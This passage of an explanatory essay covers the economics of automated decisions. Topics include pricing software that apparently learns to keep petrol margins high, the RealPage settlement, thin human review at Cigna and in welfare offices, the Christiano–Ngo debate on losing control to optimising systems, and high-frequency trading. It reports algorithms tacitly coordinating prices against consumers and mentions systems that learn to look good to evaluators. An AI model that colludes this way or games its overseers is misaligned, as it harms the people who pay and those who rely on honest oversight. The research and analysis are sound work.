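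Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station with a good manager might both buy the software and earn more for other reasons. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as an indirect measure of whether headquarters had encouraged or subsidised it. A decision at headquarters should have little to do with the quality of one station's manager. The method would fail if the brands that promoted the software also changed their pricing policy in other ways at the same time.

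The outcome was each station's margin, the difference between its retail price and the wholesale price. The estimates changed between an early draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, and the version that a journal later accepted:

| | January 2021 draft | Accepted version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stations counted as adopters | about 30% | about 20% |
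| Average rise in margins after adoption | about 9% | about 15% |
| Rise where every station in a small market adopted | about 38% (two stations) | almost 40% (two or three stations) |

The average depends on how the researchers identify adopters, so neither 9 nor 15 per cent is very reliable as an exact figure. The pattern across markets is more stable across the two versions. In both, margins rose only at stations with local competitors, and in the smallest markets they rose only when every station had adopted the software. If the software had only predicted demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors. In the 2021 draft, prices in two-station markets rose by about 4 cents a litre when both stations adopted, which adds about €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

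After both stations in a market adopted the software, each became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Margins began to increase only about a year after adoption. In the 2021 draft, the researchers interpret this delay as a sign that the software was learning not to compete, as in the simulations. The comparison is loose, because a station that changed its price ten times a day would make only 3,650 changes in a year, far fewer than the programs in Calvano's simulations needed. The software must have learned faster, trained on other data, or come with a rule for matching price cuts. The researchers had no direct evidence of illegal conduct by any petrol brand or software company.

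These results don't fit the lenders' game very well. In two-station markets, a station that adopted alone saw no change in its margin, so it had little to gain from being first, though it might still have saved on staff or sold more petrol. Its rival could have refused the software without losing margin. When both adopted, both gained and drivers paid more. The best-measured case of adoption therefore shows that software can spread because it profits its users at other people's expense, which is a different problem from a race that leaves every firm worse off.

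Clark and Ershov also report that software developers claim most of their customers let the algorithms operate without human intervention. Developers have a reason to advertise this, but if they are right, these programs have a good deal of authority.

According to Clark and Ershov, economic theory had produced no consensus as of 2023 on whether pricing algorithms would generally coordinate, since some combinations of algorithms made markets more competitive. They wanted competition authorities to find out which software petrol stations use, because the authorities would need one remedy if rivals shared a program and another if rivals' separate programs had learned to coordinate.

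### The RealPage case

American courts have had to consider the first situation in cases about landlords who use the same program. RealPage, a Texas software company, recommends rents to landlords every day. By 2023, tenants and others had brought more than 20 lawsuits against it. The federal government sued in 2024, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential data and align their rents. Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025) described the case as one of the first to accuse companies of coordinating with competitors through software.

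RealPage settled in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, as Fortune (2025) reported. It agreed to three years under a monitor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) presents the deal as a ban on using competitors' sensitive information to set rents. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists more specific terms:

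- The software may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent.
- Developers may train its models on confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old.
- The models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned prices between competitors.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the RealPage settlement in May 2026, according to *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (MLex, 2026). WSOC-TV reported that the final judgment was nearly 40 pages long. The government also pursued the landlords. The same court approved a settlement with Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units, and *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (Mealey's, 2026) reported a judgment covering another landlord,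 LivCor, in July.

It is doubtful that this changed the payoffs enough to matter. Greystar also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, Courthouse News reported, which is less than $9 for each unit it manages. A landlord could recover that by raising the rent by $1 a month for nine months. In *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, the law firm Taft called the federal case "much ado about nothing" and told landlords they could mostly carry on as before. That may understate the effect of losing access to rivals' current data, if the software's value came from those data. It is too early to know how rents will respond.

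The settlement would not affect programs like Calvano's, which shared no confidential data and never communicated. Clark and Ershov wrote that in most jurisdictions a firm breaks no competition law by independently adopting software that then learns to keep prices high. The expected penalty for such a firm is close to zero. Authorities could change this. Calvano and colleagues suggest that they obtain a suspicious algorithm and test it in a simulated market, which they can't do with a human manager. They could, for example, simulate a rival's price cut and see whether the algorithm retaliates.

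### Budget cuts in public agencies

A welfare office can't lose claimants to a competitor, but it comes under pressure to automate when its budget no longer covers its work. In the earlier example, which uses invented figures, an office with 100,000 claims a year can pay clerks $21 per decision, or buy a program for $600,000 and pay $1 per decision. The clerks cost $2.1 million a year. If the government cuts the office's budget to $1.5 million, the clerks can decide only about 71,000 claims, and the other 29,000 people wait. The program could decide every claim in its first year for $700,000.

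Before the cut, officials could weigh the program against clerks who gave each claim proper attention. Now the alternative is a backlog, which also leaves people without money. An official may believe that the program makes too many mistakes and still conclude that it is the better option. The cut may also remove the staff who would have checked the program's decisions.

Tight budgets can also prevent adoption, because software costs money before it saves any. An office with 3,000 claims spends $63,000 a year on clerks' decisions. If its budget falls to $45,000, it can't buy a $600,000 program. Even a tenth share would cost it $63,000 in the first year, including $3,000 in running costs. It can adopt the program only if the supplier spreads the payments for that share, for instance by charging $20,000 a year for three years. Cuts should therefore push large agencies towards automation more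 than small ones, unless suppliers offer small agencies easy terms.

The evidence that tight budgets have caused agencies to automate decisions is much less direct than the evidence on petrol margins. A budget document that forecasts savings shows that officials hoped to save money, but a well-funded agency would welcome savings too. To show that budget cuts caused automation, researchers would have to compare similar agencies that lost different amounts of funding for reasons unrelated to their views on software. A change in a national funding formula might provide such a comparison, as decisions at brand headquarters did for petrol stations. If agencies with deeper cuts automated more, and with less checking, that would support the argument.

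There is also reason to doubt that budget cuts alone are enough to spread automated decisions. Statistical scoring has been cheap for decades, and public agencies have had many rounds of cuts in that time, yet Narayanan and Kapoor saw signs that adoption in high-stakes work remains slow. Budget pressure is easier to relieve than competition. A legislature can restore one agency's funding without persuading any other agency to hold back, whereas a lender in the two-firm game needs its rival to cooperate.

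### Christiano and Ngo on measurable goals

Some researchers expect pressure of this kind to affect all of society. In 2019 Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, argued that society could gradually lose control of its future to systems that pursue easily measured goals. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, later published a critique, which the two debated at length.

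Christiano argued that a campaign can use trial and error to find messages that win a person's vote. Helping that person decide whether the candidate would be good for the country is much harder, because no quick result shows whether the advice was right. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. He thought people would correct bad proxies for a while, but the corrections would eventually become too complicated for them to work out. He also expected countries that slowed down to fall behind economically and militarily.

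Ngo doubted that the pressure to hand over control would be so strong. The largest technology companies have huge cash reserves, so they don't have to adopt everything that raises short-term profit. Governments regulate banks and hospitals heavily to prevent harms much smaller than those Christiano described. Ngo thought police forces and government departments hardly respond to outside pressure. Politicians don't even follow economists' advice on raising economic growth, although growth is easy to measure and voters like it.

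Christiano replied that his argument did not require competition to become fiercer. If measurable goals become easier to achieve, organisations that pursue them will succeed more and control a growing share of resources. Ngo answered that this holds only where success depends on people looking at the measure. In other cases, organisations that choose a bad measure suffer for it. For example, a company that maximises this year's revenue is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable growth. Christiano countered that long-term profit and survival are also easy to measure, and that firms do well partly because their short-term measures lead towards those goals.

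An organisation has more reason to correct a bad measure when it bears the losses itself. A lender that approves bad loans loses its own money, so it has a reason to correct its program. A petrol station whose software raises margins has no such reason, because drivers pay. The welfare office that flags honest people with irregular hours may even look more successful, since it records more overpayments. Ngo partly allowed for this, accepting that an organisation can prosper by pursuing a poor measure if its success depends on politicians who look only at that measure. Many public agencies are in this position.

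Ngo also pointed out that search engines optimise simple measures and still give people much better access to information, so narrow tools can improve people's ability to steer society. He thought Christiano needed to show that the harms would outweigh such gains. Christiano agreed that people might benefit enormously, but he argued that human reasoning, once the only thing steering the future, would have a smaller share of influence as automated reasoning improved. Ngo said that someone could have made the same complaint centuries ago about machines replacing muscle. Christiano thought the cases differed because physical power serves any long-term goal equally well, while automated reasoning may be easier to direct at some goals than at others.

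Ngo then raised Facebook's news feed, which he thought steered society towards political polarisation in a weak sense, without being an agent that plans. Christiano thought it did not meaningfully steer anything, any more than a toaster steers the world towards more toast. He argued that the feed selects posts for short-term results, and polarisation is a side effect. Improving the feed would not make it better at polarising people, whereas improving a system that chose posts for their long-term political effects would. He considered repeated experiments on users closer to steering, since a company that ran them on more people over longer periods would push society towards whatever result it was selecting for.

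If Christiano is right about the feed, his larger warning is really about systems that understand the world in detail, not simple optimisers. He said during the debate that these were the systems he had in mind, and that he had not meant to limit his argument to narrow ones. Ngo added a note to his critique saying that he had apparently misread the argument and no longer fully endorsed that part. Ngo's doubts about competitive pressure still apply to the claim that organisations will have to adopt narrow tools. A feed can also do a lot of damage through side effects without steering anything.

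Late in the exchange, Ngo distinguished measurements cheap enough to train a system on from more expensive ones that people can use to decide whether to keep it. The welfare office could not afford to investigate every past claim in its data thoroughly, but it could investigate 200 flagged claims and discover that most of the claimants were honest. Christiano expected a smaller gap between the two, because developers would adjust their training until systems also did well on the expensive measurements. He worried about systems that learn to look good to whoever evaluates them, but a formula that ranks benefit claims gives a claim the same score whether or not anyone intends to audit it.

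## Why human review is often thin

A welfare office that can afford to investigate 200 of its program's decisions may still choose not to, because the office pays for the investigations and most of the benefit goes to claimants. How much an organisation reviews therefore depends on how much of the harm from a mistake falls on the organisation itself. Review also helps only to the extent that reviewers notice mistakes.

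### When review pays for itself

Let *p* be the share of a system's decisions that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer catches and corrects, and *H* the harm each wrong decision does, in dollars. Reviewing one decision then prevents *p* × *d* × *H* of harm on average. The organisation that deploys the system bears only a share *s* of that harm, for example through refunds or lost customers, and it pays *c* for the review. If it considers only its own costs, it will review decisions when

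*p* × *d* × *s* × *H* > *c*

Suppose that 2 per cent of decisions are wrong and that each wrong decision does $1,000 of harm, of which the organisation bears 10 per cent. Suppose also that reviewers catch 60 per cent of wrong decisions and that each review costs $5 (all figures in this part are invented). Each review then prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × $1,000 = $12 of harm, of which the organisation would have borne $1.20. Society as a whole gains $7 from the review, but the organisation loses $3.80. Reviewing every decision would make financial sense for the organisation only if it bore at least about 42 per cent of the harm, which is why liability rules that raise that share can matter so much.

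Reviewing every decision is not always worthwhile, even for society as a whole. Suppose 0.5 per cent of decisions are wrong, and a $5 review prevents an average of $3 of harm. The money would do more good elsewhere. An organisation that leaves a decision unreviewed is therefore not necessarily negligent.

An organisation can also review only the decisions that are most likely to be wrong, such as those with missing records or scores close to the cutoff. Suppose the original 2 per cent error rate applies and the riskiest tenth of cases contains half the errors. For an office that makes 100,000 decisions a year, the two policies compare as follows:

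| | Review every decision | Review the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of review | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Errors caught | 1,200 | 600 |
| Harm prevented | $1,200,000 | $600,000 |
| Harm the office would have borne | $120,000 | $60,000 |

Averaged over all 100,000 decisions, the targeted policy costs $0.50 per decision and saves the office $0.60, so even a selfish office would adopt it. But if the office bore 8 per cent of the harm instead of 10, it would save only $0.48 and would drop the policy. Society would also gain from reviewing the remaining decisions, but the office would not. About 1.1 per cent of them are wrong, so a $5 review prevents $6.67 of harm on average, of which only $0.67 would have fallen on the office.

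The inequality leaves out reviewers' own mistakes. If they wrongly overturn 1 per cent of correct decisions, and each reversal also does $1,000 of harm, they cause $9.80 of harm per review while preventing $12. The net benefit of $2.20 no longer covers the $5 cost. This is a realistic worry, since most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

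The organisation also chooses how long each review takes. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, a five-minute review costs $5 and a six-second glance costs 10 cents. Suppose the five-minute review catches 60 per cent of errors and the glance catches 6 per cent. The glance then returns 12 cents to the organisation, slightly more than it costs, so the organisation prefers it to both the longer review and no review. The glance is even more attractive if customers or regulators ask only whether a person approved the decision. Society gains a net $1.10 from the glance, compared with $7 from the five-minute review.

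### Cheaper automation and slow-moving verification costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, ask what happens as automation becomes cheaper and checking does not. They are concerned with AI agents, software that receives a goal and then plans and carries out many steps by itself. For every task they compare the cost of automating it with the cost of having a person verify the result. The cost of automating falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying depends on human time:

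cost to verify = wage × feedback time ÷ experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether the work was good. It may be milliseconds for an error in code and years for an investment in a new company. Experience shortens the wait because an expert can often tell early how something will turn out.

An organisation automates a task when doing so costs less than paying a person, and it verifies the result when the cost fits its verification budget. This gives four zones of work:

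| | Verification fits the budget | Verification exceeds the budget |
|---|---|---|
| A machine is cheaper | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| A person is cheaper | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

A task can move into the runaway risk zone without any change in the machine. In an invented example, the wage is $50 an hour, the feedback time is two hours and the experience level is 10, so verification costs $10. If the budget is $15, the task is in the safe zone. If experience falls to 5, verification costs $20, which exceeds the budget, and the organisation stops checking.

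Catalini and colleagues expect experience to fall because people acquire it by doing the routine work that machines take over, a problem they call the "missing junior loop". In their model, a workforce gains experience from practice and loses a fixed fraction of it each year, so its experience settles at the yearly amount of practice divided by that fraction. If workers gain one unit a year and lose a tenth of what they have, their experience settles at 10. If practice halves, it settles at 5. Hiring the best remaining experts may not help, because their wages can rise faster than their speed. Developers can also use these experts' corrections as data to automate more of the work.

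An organisation may rationally deploy a system it cannot verify, for the same reason that the office in the earlier example skips reviews. In the model, each firm bears some fraction of the social cost of its unverified work, and this fraction plays the same role as *s*. When nobody holds firms responsible and the harm is spread thinly or appears late, the fraction approaches zero, and so does the effort firms put into verification.

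Catalini and colleagues describe a problem that the simple inequality leaves out. When one firm works out how to check a system, its rivals can use the resulting tools and precedents without paying for them, so each firm has a reason to wait for another to do it first. Buyers may also be unable to tell checked work from unchecked work, in which case the cheaper, unchecked product drives out the checked one.

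The argument is theoretical, and much of its pessimism comes from assumptions about institutions. The core model assumes that computing power grows while verification budgets stay fixed, so machines almost inevitably produce more than people can check. In an extension, firms choose their own budgets, and a firm that bears some of the cost of failure spends more on verification as it deploys more agents. Cheap automation therefore leads to thin oversight mainly when the firms using it don't bear the cost of its mistakes.

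Catalini and colleagues say the bad outcome is "not inevitable". They propose tools that condense an agent's behaviour into signals a person can check quickly, simulated practice for junior staff, and systems that behave cautiously when nobody can verify them. They are sceptical of using one AI system to check another, because similar systems tend to share blind spots, so the check would create false confidence.

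The output of a simple optimiser can be easy or hard to check. A clerk can often recheck a benefit claim against pay records quickly, but the office skips the check because claimants bear the harm of any errors. A prediction that a defendant will reoffend can be much harder to check, even if it comes from a formula with three inputs. It may take two years to learn whether the prediction was right, and if the court jails him, nobody will ever find out.

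A fixed formula is easier to check by sampling than an agent that plans a new course of action each time, because its past decisions are a good guide to its future ones until the inputs or the population change. Catalini and colleagues expect organisations to resort to sampling in either case, because no workforce can grow as fast as the volume of automated work. Reviewing 400 random decisions at $5 each costs $2,000 instead of $500,000. If the reviewers find 8 errors and miss none, the true error rate is probably between 1 and 4 per cent. The office can then tell whether its program is badly broken, but the review does nothing for a claimant whose case was outside the sample.

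### Why reviewers stop trying

A reviewer's effort depends partly on whether it will make any difference. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that must give the final say to either an employee or an AI system. The employee can work to discover which option is best. The AI finds the organisation's preferred option with a known probability and otherwise makes no recommendation. The employee's preferences may differ slightly from the organisation's, as when a driver would like to pass through a friend's town for lunch.

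If the AI has the final say and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the employee's work matters only in the other 20 per cent of cases, so she is tempted to stop paying attention. Giving her the final say makes her work harder, because her own discoveries then always count. Even then, she puts in somewhat less effort if the AI's choice is an acceptable substitute for her own. In both arrangements, she works less as the AI improves.

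An invented example shows how this can change an organisation's choice. Suppose that the employee would find a good option in 60 per cent of cases if she worked alone. Her preferred option gives the organisation 90 per cent of the value it could get, while the AI's preferred option gives her only half the benefit of her own. If each additional bit of effort costs her proportionally more than the last, the model's equations give these results:

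| | Employee has the final say | AI has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which she finds a good option | 36% | 12% |
| Share of the possible value the organisation gets | 83.6% | 82.2% |

The organisation does slightly better by leaving the employee in charge, even though the AI succeeds far more often and always picks what the organisation wants. This counts against the idea that useful systems must end up with authority, because in this example a purely self-interested organisation withholds it. Athey and colleagues also show that an organisation may prefer a less reliable AI than it could have, or one biased towards options the employee dislikes, to keep her alert.

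This incentive weakens when the harm falls on outsiders, because the organisation then gains less from the employee's attention. The model also assumes that the AI says nothing when it has no answer, which tells the employee when she is needed. A program that ranks benefit claims gives every claim a score, including those it has badly misjudged, so its reviewers get no such signal. (Athey and colleagues do consider an AI that sometimes recommends the wrong option, but they focus on its effect on effort rather than on how people would spot the errors.)

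Reviewers' effort also affects whether review is worthwhile. Suppose a better program lowers the error rate from 2 to 1 per cent, and its reviewers relax and catch only 40 per cent of errors instead of 60. A review now prevents $4 of harm on average instead of $12, which is less than the $5 it costs. An organisation that improves its program may therefore have a good reason to cut its reviewers, leaving almost nobody to look for the remaining errors.

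### How many errors reviewers catch

Experiments on automation bias measure how people behave when a machine's advice is wrong. Psychologists distinguish errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, from errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice despite having evidence against it. A clerk who never opens the file of a low-scoring claimant risks an error of omission. She commits an error of commission if she opens the file of a high-scoring claimant, sees that his income is correct and stops his payments anyway.

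In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues tested errors of commission by having 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20 per cent correctly and the most experienced about 46 per cent. Experience helped a great deal, as Catalini and colleagues' model assumes, but even the experts were often misled by bad advice.

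Later evidence suggests that training people about AI doesn't remove the problem. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed at least 20 hours of AI training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Those who received unaltered recommendations scored about 85 per cent on average, compared with about 73 per cent for those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases.

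Given these results, the 60 per cent catch rate in the earlier example looks optimistic for inexperienced reviewers, though neither experiment measured exactly that. The doctors and radiologists were making diagnoses rather than auditing a stream of finished decisions, and they saw far more errors than a good system would produce. An office worker who sees one wrong decision in fifty may be less vigilant than they were. But she deals with real claimants and may face real consequences, unlike participants in an experiment.

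Many governments have relied on human reviewers to make algorithms safe. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's recommendation, and some require meaningful human involvement. An agency can easily satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Telling officials that they have discretion does not give them the time or ability to use it well.

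Green found two flaws in this approach. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight that the policies expect of them. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because an agency can point to its human reviewers as a safeguard. The agency and its supplier can then avoid responsibility for the harm, and in the worst case the reviewer is blamed for failing at a task that nobody could have done at that speed. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green similarly says that the people who oversee Google's decisions to ban Gmail accounts are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review.

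Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for the decision at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. This would make it harder to use a nominal reviewer as an excuse. It would also take time and money, and an agency under pressure to clear a backlog might produce a weak study that few members of the public have the expertise to challenge.

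Evidence that reviewers often fail does not show that a system would do better without them. A reviewer who catches only one error in five may still be worth keeping if he costs little and rarely overturns a correct decision, provided that nobody treats his presence as a reason to give the system more authority than it would otherwise have.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known figures on brief reviews come from the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal documents showing that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Five minutes each would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of more than 70 doctors over those two months.

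The system, called PXDX, used fixed rules and was not a simple optimiser. Staff listed the tests and procedures that Cigna would pay for with each diagnosis. The computer flagged claims that did not match the list, and doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, according to former employees. One former doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them was incorrect, but it declined to explain why. It said that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not prevent anyone from getting care. But former Cigna doctors confirmed that they had used the system to reject claims quickly.

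Former Cigna executives said that denying a claim in the usual way, with a review by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it made more sense to pay for a cheap test. The cost of review therefore protected patients, because Cigna would not spend $300 to avoid paying $200. Once a computer and an electronic signature made denials almost free, the company could profitably refuse claims it used to pay without review.

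An internal presentation from 2014 shows how this worked for one test of the nervous system. Cigna had been paying every claim for it. Officials estimated that adding the test to the list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, roughly $135 per denial. If reviewing each claim had cost a few hundred dollars, the saving would have disappeared. The officials acknowledged that the denials would create "a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test anyway.

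A wrong denial can even be profitable, which is worse than the inequality at the start of this section allows. Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PXDX denial. Suppose it wrongly denies a $350 blood test, and the patient is as likely to appeal as anyone else. Even if every appeal succeeds, the insurer can expect to pay only $17.50 of the $350 it owes, plus the cost of handling the appeal. Correcting the mistake in advance would leave it worse off by most of the $350. Here *s* is negative, and an insurer that cares only about this year's costs would not want a reviewer who catches errors, even an unpaid one.

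None of this establishes how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Alan Muney, who designed the system, said it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, including claims for useless or harmful care, and that lower spending benefited everyone. If the list was accurate, reading every file carefully would have changed little. One patient, himself a physician, appealed over a $350 vitamin D test and lost, then won seven months after the test when an outside doctor read his records. His case shows that the list could be wrong and that Cigna's own appeal did not correct the error, but one case is not enough to estimate the error rate. Cigna could have estimated it by having doctors read a few hundred randomly chosen files.

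### The nH Predict lawsuit

Muney said he had earlier helped build a similar bulk-denial system at UnitedHealthcare, which told ProPublica that its technology complied with the law. UnitedHealthcare's parent, UnitedHealth Group, now faces a lawsuit over a different product. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) describes the case as a proposed class action alleging that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth violated patients' insurance agreements by using an AI program, nH Predict, to deny coverage.

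The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023. Both patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the American public insurance scheme for older people, and the dispute is over coverage of care after an illness or hospital stay. The plaintiffs allege that a program called nH Predict overrode physicians' judgement, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth disputes that nH Predict decides coverage, and its *Defendants Response to Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes it as a tool that care coordinators use.

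Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* records that a judge allowed part of the case to continue in February 2025. The surviving claims are about a promise in the plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the legal question is close to whether human review was real. If a clinician signed each denial but always followed the program, the court may have to decide which of them made the decision.

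Answering this requires internal records, and the parties have spent much of the case arguing over them. UnitedHealth asked the court to limit discovery at first to whether the program had replaced physicians in decisions about the named plaintiffs. The court refused in September 2025, as Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to produce documents, in full or in part, in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had requested.

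The court reset the timetable in May 2026 with an *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. The court had not yet decided whether the case could proceed as a class action, and the allegations remain unproven. More than two years after the lawsuit began, the plaintiffs still needed a court order to get documents they had requested, which shows how long outsiders can take to find out whether anybody reviewed a decision.

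### When people correct the machine

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were much better at resisting a tool's errors than research on automation bias would suggest. The county uses a statistical tool to score calls to its child-abuse hotline, and workers decide which calls to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the displayed scores with the scores the tool should have produced. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

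This is strong evidence because the errors were accidental and the workers were doing their real jobs. Nobody had told them which scores were wrong, so they must have noticed that some scores did not fit the other information they had, such as what the caller said or the family records they could look up. They may still have missed some errors. A Cigna doctor who signs a batch of denials without opening a file has nothing to compare with the computer's output.

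The Allegheny workers were also responsible for judging each call themselves, using the tool's score as advice. Asking workers to form a view before they see the score would preserve some of this independence. It would also make each case more expensive, so the practice is most likely to survive where an organisation bears the consequences of its errors or where a mistake would bring terrible publicity, as in child protection.

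*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, showed gains. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

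The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most of the systems in them are much weaker than current ones. The trial by Qazi and colleagues shows that a newer and more fluent system could still mislead good doctors in 2025, although it tested deliberately corrupted advice rather than the system's ordinary performance. As AI improves, human corrections will presumably do harm on average in more tasks.

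That finding makes thin review easier to defend in some cases. If a formula is more accurate than the officials who check it, an office that tells them to intervene less may be helping its claimants. But an official who slightly lowers average accuracy by second-guessing ordinary decisions might still catch the few absurd ones, such as a payment stopped because two people share a name. An office could keep most of that benefit by letting officials overturn a decision only when they can point to a fact that the formula did not have. They would need enough time to find such facts, and some decisions allow no time for that.

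## Decisions too fast for a person: trading and weapons

A trader who takes half a second to approve a purchase may lose the shares to a rival's program. Where the first to act wins, the main drawback of human review is the reviewer's reaction time rather than their wages, so hiring cheaper or more alert reviewers does little to help. Firms in such contests therefore stop approving individual actions, but they can still decide beforehand how much a program may buy, at what prices, and what should make it stop.

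The earlier inequality needs one more term to describe this. If *V* is the average value of what a firm loses by acting late, review pays only when

*p* × *d* × *s* × *H* > *c* + *V*

Suppose, using invented figures, that checking an order costs a firm 10 cents of a trader's time and prevents an average of 30 cents in losses, all of which the firm would have borne (*s* = 1). The firm would check its orders. If the delay also cost it $2 in missed trades, it would stop. Stricter liability would not change that, because the firm already pays for all of its mistakes. A limit that a computer enforces is much more attractive because it adds almost no delay.

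### The race for speed

Much of the race in financial markets is over prices that have just gone out of date. Suppose a firm offers to sell shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for $100.00 each. The price of S&P 500 futures then jumps in Chicago, and each share is now worth $100.04. The firm tries to cancel its offer before its rivals can buy. Everyone has the same news and understands it, so speed alone decides who gets the four cents.

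Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed the design of the exchanges, which treat time as continuous and process messages one at a time. Even if several firms with identical machines react at the same instant, the exchange processes one message first, and that firm wins. If five equally fast firms race and one of them made the offer, it has a one-in-five chance of cancelling in time, while a slower firm has no chance. Firms recover their losses on offers they fail to cancel by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, so investors pay for the race. Each firm gains by getting slightly faster than its rivals, but the firms gain nothing as a group, as with the two lenders in the adoption game.

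Budish and his co-authors proposed that exchanges collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then settle them all at one price. A lead of 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) would then help a firm only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which would happen one time in 10,000. Otherwise the firm that made the offer would have time to cancel it, and the firms trying to buy would have to outbid each other for any shares still on offer. In a letter to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, Budish and colleagues added that the reform should also make small, sudden crashes less likely. But no person can approve an order in a tenth of a second, so the reform would remove the reward for being microseconds faster without bringing back human approval.

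Researchers had trouble measuring the race because ordinary market data leave out the losers' failed orders. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which include failed attempts, for 350 large companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015. An average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 per cent of races, the loser's message arrived slightly before the winner's, but small random delays in the exchange's computers reversed the order.

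These races accounted for about 22 per cent of trading in FTSE 100 shares. The average race was worth only about £2, and six firms won 82 per cent of the races. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the races add about 0.53 basis points to the cost of other trades, or 53p on a £10,000 trade, and that ending them would reduce the cost of trading by 17 per cent. Their worldwide estimate of $5 billion a year is much less certain because it extrapolates from British shares in 2015. They also acknowledge that electronic trading has made trading cheaper overall, so although the races waste money, investors are probably still better off than when people traded on exchange floors. Trading programs did far more harm in two incidents where their owners had set the wrong limits or none.

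### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, major American share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell another 5 or 6 per cent in a few minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The fall briefly erased about $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney (2010). Staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, reconstructed the afternoon in an official report, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of it.

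The staff traced the fall to a fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (S&P 500 futures), worth about $4.1 billion in total. It used a fixed-rule program, not a simple optimiser, which was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Volume was a proxy for how much selling the market could absorb. To use invented figures, if traders had exchanged 10,000 contracts in the previous minute, the program would try to sell 900. If the same traders then passed contracts back and forth until volume doubled, it would try to sell 1,800, even though there were no new buyers.

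| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling into a nervous market. The value of outstanding offers to buy E-Minis has already fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. |
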